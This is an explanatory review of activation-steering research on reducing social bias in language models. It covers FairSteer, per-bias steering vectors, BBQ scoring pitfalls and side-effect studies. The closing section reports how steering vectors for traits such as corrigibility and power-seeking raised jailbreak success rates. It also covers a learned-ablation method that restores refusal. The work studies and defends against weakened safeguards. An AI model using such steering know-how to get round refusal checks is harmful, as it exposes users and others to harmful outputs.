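Asking the model to be fair or to reconsider its answer made almost no difference. Neutral placeholders worked much better, although accuracy on the unambiguous sentences fell from 94.9% to 90.3%. The correlation stayed at 0.88 or higher with the same method on the other three models.

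The last two remedies state the reverse of common stereotypes, such as that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. Unrelated sentences such as "all people are alive" had no such effect, so the content of the statement matters. With "all", the model became more accurate on sentences that contradict the stereotype (95.4%) than on those that fit it (80.5%), so the negative correlation means the bias was partly reversed. Even a correlation of zero would not show that a model is fair, because it could have large biases in a new pattern. On Falcon 40B, the statement did not reverse the pattern, and the correlation was still 0.87.

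Worked examples reduced the amount of bias more than they changed its pattern. A prompt with 100 examples that defied stereotypes, most of them about the occupations with the largest bias, lowered Llama 3 8B's overall bias to 15.1%. The correlation remained at least 0.90 however the researchers chose the examples.

### FairSteer: detecting a biased state first

Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, edit hidden states instead of the prompt, and only when a probe detects bias. The method has three steps:

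1. Train a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token to distinguish stereotyped answers from unbiased ones.
2. Take 110 BBQ questions that lack the information needed to answer them. End each one with the letter of the stereotyped answer and, in a second version, with the letter of "not enough information". The difference of means is the steering vector.
3. At run time, apply the probe at one middle layer. If it estimates the probability of an unbiased answer at less than 50%, add the vector, and otherwise leave the state unchanged.

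The table shows accuracy on BBQ without worked examples. A sixth model, Vicuna 13B, improved from 63.7% to 77.7% with the full method, but its published results for constant steering are identical to those of Vicuna 7B, probably because of a copying error.

| Model | No steering | Vector always added | Vector added when the probe detects bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.2% | 39.3% | 46.3% |
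| Llama 2 13B | 48.6% | 52.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0% | 62.2% | 90.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.3% | 55.5% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.2% | 59.8% | 73.4% |

The probe accounts for much of the improvement. On Llama 3 and Mistral, adding the vector every time made both models less accurate than not steering them, probably because the vector pushes them toward answering "not enough information" even when the text contains the answer.

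The probe had an advantage on BBQ. Its data included 58,492 BBQ examples, the size of the whole benchmark, and four fifths of the data was used for training, so the probe had been trained on most of the test questions and their labels. The other tests used different data, and the gains there were mostly smaller. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a matching one about another group, so 50% means no preference. Steering lowered this share by only about one point on average, for example from 67.8% to 66.8% on Llama 3. On open-ended text, which GPT-4 rated for bias on a scale of 0 to 99, steering lowered the rating by 0.2 to 6.1 points, depending on the model.

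General ability hardly changed. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most 0.4 points. However, the probe's training data also included 10,266 MMLU questions, all labeled unbiased, so it had learned not to intervene on such questions. Scores on two science tests whose questions were not in the training data changed by at most 0.2 points.

### Eight vectors for eight kinds of bias

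*Shifting Perspectives* (by Siddique, Khalid and colleagues) uses a separate vector for each of eight kinds of bias, such as age, gender and religion, and adds it to every input. Each vector is the first principal component of the differences in 300 pairs of BBQ questions, where the two inputs in a pair differ only in the answer letter at the end. For six of the vectors, the researchers also preceded each question with a sentence asking the model to consider that kind of bias, because this raised accuracy on validation questions. They used the same validation questions to choose the layer (13 or 14) and the steering strength.

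They compared the vectors with three other methods on Mistral 7B. The first was a prompt with instructions to be fair and avoid stereotypes. The second, Self-Debias, generates several answers and asks the model which ones are biased. The third was fine-tuning, which trained LoRA matrices on the same BBQ data. The table averages the published scores over the kinds of bias in each test, and higher scores are better in every column.

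| Method | BBQ | CLEAR-Bias | StereoSet | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52.1 | 68.5 | 70.6 | 50.7 |
| Prompting | 61.1 | 73.7 | 67.3 | 34.4 |
| Self-Debias | 55.4 | 70.1 | not applicable | 41.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 58.4 | 70.7 | 79.4 | 27.3 |
| Steering vectors | 65.0 | 76.8 | 71.6 | 46.8 |

The gain on CLEAR-Bias, which combines questions about stereotypes with jailbreak prompts, is useful evidence because the vectors were not built on that dataset. On StereoSet, which checks whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotyped text than to text that defies the stereotype, the vectors added only one point on average and made the religion score worse. Religion was also an exception on BBQ, where the vector reached 58.0% and the fairness prompt 65.7%.

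Steering appears to harm MMLU performance less than the other methods do, but the comparison may be unfair to them. Fine-tuning left the model barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so that training run evidently damaged it. The 16-point drop from prompting with one sentence about fairness is also surprising, since Yang and colleagues found that prompting had few side effects. The sentence may have changed the form of Mistral's answers so that the scoring missed correct ones, but the published results don't show whether this happened.

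As with other vectors built from multiple-choice pairs, these steering vectors could partly push the model toward certain answer letters. Siddique and colleagues did not reassign the letters after building the vectors to test for this.

### When "unknown" is the rewarded answer

Each BBQ question offers two people or groups and an "unknown" option such as "can't answer". In one question, the police stop a car with David Li and Timothy Schneider in it, and the model is asked who was driving. Mistral answered "David Li" without steering and "Can't answer" with it. Half of the benchmark's questions, including this one, lack the information needed to choose a person or group, so "unknown" is correct. The other half include that information. A model that always answered "unknown" would therefore score 50%, nearly as much as Mistral did without steering.

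A combined accuracy score may not show how steering affected accuracy on each type of question. The steered Mistral's 65% could mean that it answered every ambiguous question correctly and only 30% of the unambiguous ones, or the reverse. Llama 3 with FairSteer must have answered at least 80% of the unambiguous questions correctly to reach 90.2% overall, so it did not simply stop choosing between people.

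BBQ's official bias scores separate the two halves but have a similar problem. If $n$ answers name a person or group and $n_s$ of them fit the stereotype, the lean toward the stereotype is

$$s = 2\,\frac{n_s}{n} - 1$$

For unambiguous questions, $s$ is the bias score. For ambiguous questions, the score is $(1 - \text{accuracy}) \times s$, because a stereotype does more harm if the model falls back on it often. Consider an invented model before and after steering, on 100 ambiguous questions:

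| | "Unknown" | Fits the stereotype | Defies the stereotype | Lean $s$ | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| After | 90 | 8 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

The bias score falls by 70%, even though the model follows the stereotype more strongly than before when it doesn't answer "unknown". The lower score is still an improvement on these questions, since "unknown" is the right answer. But it doesn't show that the model has lost the association, which could still affect the pronoun it chooses in a story about a nurse.

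FairSteer's results show signs of this. On a scale where 100 is complete bias, Llama 3's score on ambiguous questions fell from 13.6 to 1.5, while its score on unambiguous questions fell only from 2.5 to 2.2. In four of the six models, the score on unambiguous questions changed by less than one point. These scores had little room to fall, however, because the text of an unambiguous question usually determines the answer.

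The vectors may also partly encode a tendency to answer "unknown". Li and colleagues built a separate vector for each category of bias and found cosine similarities above 0.90 between them. They conclude that the model represents fairness in much the same way for all groups. But every pair used to build the vectors contrasts a named group with the "unknown" option, so a common tendency to withhold an answer would produce the same similarity. Probes transferred less well between categories, with accuracy above 90% on the category they were trained on but below 80% on others. However, in one question about resistance to change, steering switched the answer from a 78-year-old to a 22-year-old, which was correct according to the text, and a vector that only favored "unknown" would not have done this.

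Results on a single benchmark can be misleading. In the same experiments, a rival prompting method called Causal-Guided Active Learning raised Llama 3's accuracy from 20.8% to 99.8% on UNQOVER, a set of deliberately underspecified questions, but lowered it from 71.0% to 55.5% on BBQ. A model that always answered "unknown" would score close to this on both benchmarks. FairSteer scored only 58.0% on UNQOVER but 90.2% on BBQ.

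CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet avoid this problem because they have no "unknown" option, and average gains on them were only about one point. But such tests can mislead in other ways. According to *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steering against stereotypes suppresses stereotyped outputs in pre-trained models but mainly unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models, and aggregate scores hide this difference.

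*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) builds the vector without an "unknown" answer. It runs the model on two versions of an input that differ only in a sensitive feature, such as a person's gender, and uses the difference between the hidden states. Steering succeeds if the feature no longer affects the output. The paper chooses the steering strength by measuring both the feature's effect on the output and the model's accuracy, because stronger steering can also remove information the task requires. For example, a model still has to recognize gender to work out whom "she" refers to. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) examines how far stereotypes can be separated from the ability to recognize demographic groups.

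### Effects beyond the intended bias

Steering with a vector for one kind of bias can also change another kind. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes experiments that turned 29 features related to social bias up or down in Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers had found these features with a sparse autoencoder. A feature labeled "Gender bias awareness" changed age bias as well as gender bias. The study's appendix (Durmus et al., 2024) illustrates this feature with completions of "I asked the nurse a question, and", where pronouns can reveal a stereotype. So a feature's label, which describes the texts that activate it, doesn't predict every effect of amplifying it. Another feature, associated with neutrality, reduced bias in nine social categories without harming the quality of the text.

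Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects more broadly. Their benchmark, first released in 2025 as SteeringControl, covers 18 datasets and tests five steering methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered each model to reduce bias, reduce hallucination or suppress refusal, then measured all the other behaviors. They scored success as the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that steering closes. With $y$ for accuracy before steering and $y'$ for accuracy after it, this is

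$$\frac{y' - y}{1 - y}$$

An increase from 80% to 84% counts as 20%, because it closes a fifth of the gap to 100%. Bias steering stayed below 20% for every method and model, while the best methods for suppressing refusal exceeded 50% on two of the three models. By the same formula, FairSteer closed 66% of Llama 3's gap on BBQ. The two results are not directly comparable, because Siu and colleagues also count agreement with toxic statements as bias and reject settings that change ordinary answers too much. But the difference is a reason to be cautious about FairSteer's BBQ scores.

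Reducing one form of bias sometimes increased another. On Qwen2.5 7B, selective steering, which is applied only to certain prompts, could reduce stereotyped answers on BBQ but make the model agree more often with toxic statements about groups. Steering against bias also changed hallucination rates unpredictably in two models. Selective steering reduced side effects for other targets but worked poorly against bias, because prompts about bias were too similar to ordinary instructions for the rule that switches steering on to separate them. FairSteer's probe was trained on labeled examples of biased answers, which may explain why selective steering worked better in FairSteer.

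Across all the targets, steering changed social behaviors the most, including sycophancy and judgments about morality and politics, while reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points on average. FairSteer and the eight bias vectors were tested for side effects mainly on knowledge and reasoning, where Siu and colleagues found the least change. Stable MMLU scores are therefore weak evidence that steering did not change the rest of the model's behavior.

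### A matrix of side effects

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering each of 67 behaviors, ranging from conciseness and thoroughness to the detection of harmful intent, affects the other 66. They built difference-of-means vectors for three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and kept the 47 to 52 vectors per model that reliably changed the behavior they targeted. For each vector, they generated answers to 96 prompts at five steering strengths, and a judge model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviors. They recorded the results in a matrix whose entry $M_{ij}$ is the average rate at which the score for behavior $j$ rises as the strength of vector $i$ increases.

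Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or 22 to 33 per vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of strengths, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. A single direction, running roughly from terse to elaborate answers, explained about 64% of the variation in the matrix. Many apparently separate side effects may therefore be parts of one general change in how the model answers.

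The effects were often asymmetric. On the smaller Gemma model, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The cosine similarity between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't correctly predict both effects in such a pair. Even the best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

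To forecast the effects without steering, Ong and colleagues represent the steered behavior by its steering vector $v_i$ and the affected one by a linear probe $r_j$ at a later layer. A matrix $W$, fitted on ordinary text, predicts the later layer's hidden state from the earlier one. The forecast is

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

A small example shows how asymmetry can arise. Let $W$ leave vectors unchanged, and suppose there are two behaviors:

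| Behavior | Steering vector | Probe | Effect of steering thoroughness | Effect of steering uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The thoroughness vector raises both thoroughness and the disclosure of uncertainty by 1. The uncertainty vector raises the disclosure of uncertainty by 1 but lowers thoroughness by 1. Each vector changes the behavior that the other targets, even though the two are perpendicular (cosine similarity 0). Making a fairness vector perpendicular to the vectors for other behaviors therefore does not guarantee that those behaviors stay the same.

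The forecasts are useful but rough. For the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, they gave the right direction in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.27 to 0.39, while two halves of the measurements correlated at 0.79 to 0.91, so most of the predictable variation remains unexplained. How easily the affected behavior changes in general was a better predictor of the size of an effect, but measuring this requires earlier steering experiments. All the measurements depend on the judge model. A second judge agreed closely with it, but human ratings reproduced its ordering for only 4 of 15 selected behaviors.

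### Removing the part that weakens refusal

Steering toward harmless traits can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* suggests that the cause is overlap between the steering vector and the model's refusal directions. Deleting the known refusal direction from the vector to remove this overlap has helped only a little in practice, and Ong and colleagues found that a vector's similarity to that direction did not predict its effect on refusal.

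Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, instead learn which direction to delete. Their method, Constrained Ablation for Safe Steering, starts from a finished steering vector $v$ and finds a direction $\hat r$ of length 1 to remove:

$$v^* = v - (\hat r \cdot v)\,\hat r$$

Training changes only $\hat r$, not the model. It uses three losses:

- The safety loss $L_s$ compares the steered model with the original one on harmful requests. It is high if steering lowers the probability of words that typically begin a refusal, such as "I cannot".
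- The effect loss $L_e$ measures how far the output with $v^*$ departs from the output with $v$ on prompts about the desired trait.
- The false-refusal loss $L_f$ is positive if $v^*$ makes refusals of harmless requests more likely than in the original model.

The method minimizes the first loss while keeping the other two below limits $\varepsilon_e$ and $\varepsilon_f$:

$$\min_{\hat r}\; \max_{\lambda_e,\, \lambda_f \ge 0}\; L_s + \lambda_e\,(L_e - \varepsilon_e) + \lambda_f\,(L_f - \varepsilon_f)$$

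The weights $\lambda_e$ and $\lambda_f$ change automatically during training. If $v^*$ loses too much of the desired trait, $L_e$ exceeds its limit and $\lambda_e$ grows until preserving the trait takes priority. Once $L_e$ is back within its limit, $\lambda_e$ shrinks again. Li and Kasneci set $\varepsilon_f$ to 0, so the method should not make the model safer by making it refuse harmless requests.

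The vectors tested were for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows the average success rate of jailbreak attempts across behaviors and types of attack, some of which were not included in training.

| Vector | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction deleted | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
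| Learned direction deleted | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Deleting the learned direction brought the success rate near or below the unsteered level on all three models. Li and Kasneci report that the vectors kept their intended effect in free text and that refusals of harmless requests hardly increased. They conclude that the part of a steering vector that harms safety can be separated from the part that produces the trait.

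The results on Qwen2.5 7B suggest that the method did more than remove a harmful component. Removal alone should have returned the success rate to about 24.5%, but the rate fell to 15.7%. The safety loss allows this because it keeps falling even when the steered model refuses harmful requests more often than the original model.

The projection can also add a push toward refusal that the original vector lacked. Suppose the first of two numbers measures the trait and the second measures refusal of harmful requests. The steering vector is (1, 0), which has no effect on refusal, and the learned direction is (0.28, −0.96). Deleting it gives

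$$(1, 0) - 0.28 \times (0.28, -0.96) \approx (0.92, 0.27)$$

The new vector keeps 92% of the trait and now also strengthens refusal, although there was no harmful component to remove. To measure how much of the improvement comes from the added refusal, researchers could keep the original vector unchanged, add a separately trained refusal vector, and apply the same limits on lost effect and false refusals. If this worked equally well, the improvement would not be evidence that the original vector contained a separable harmful part.
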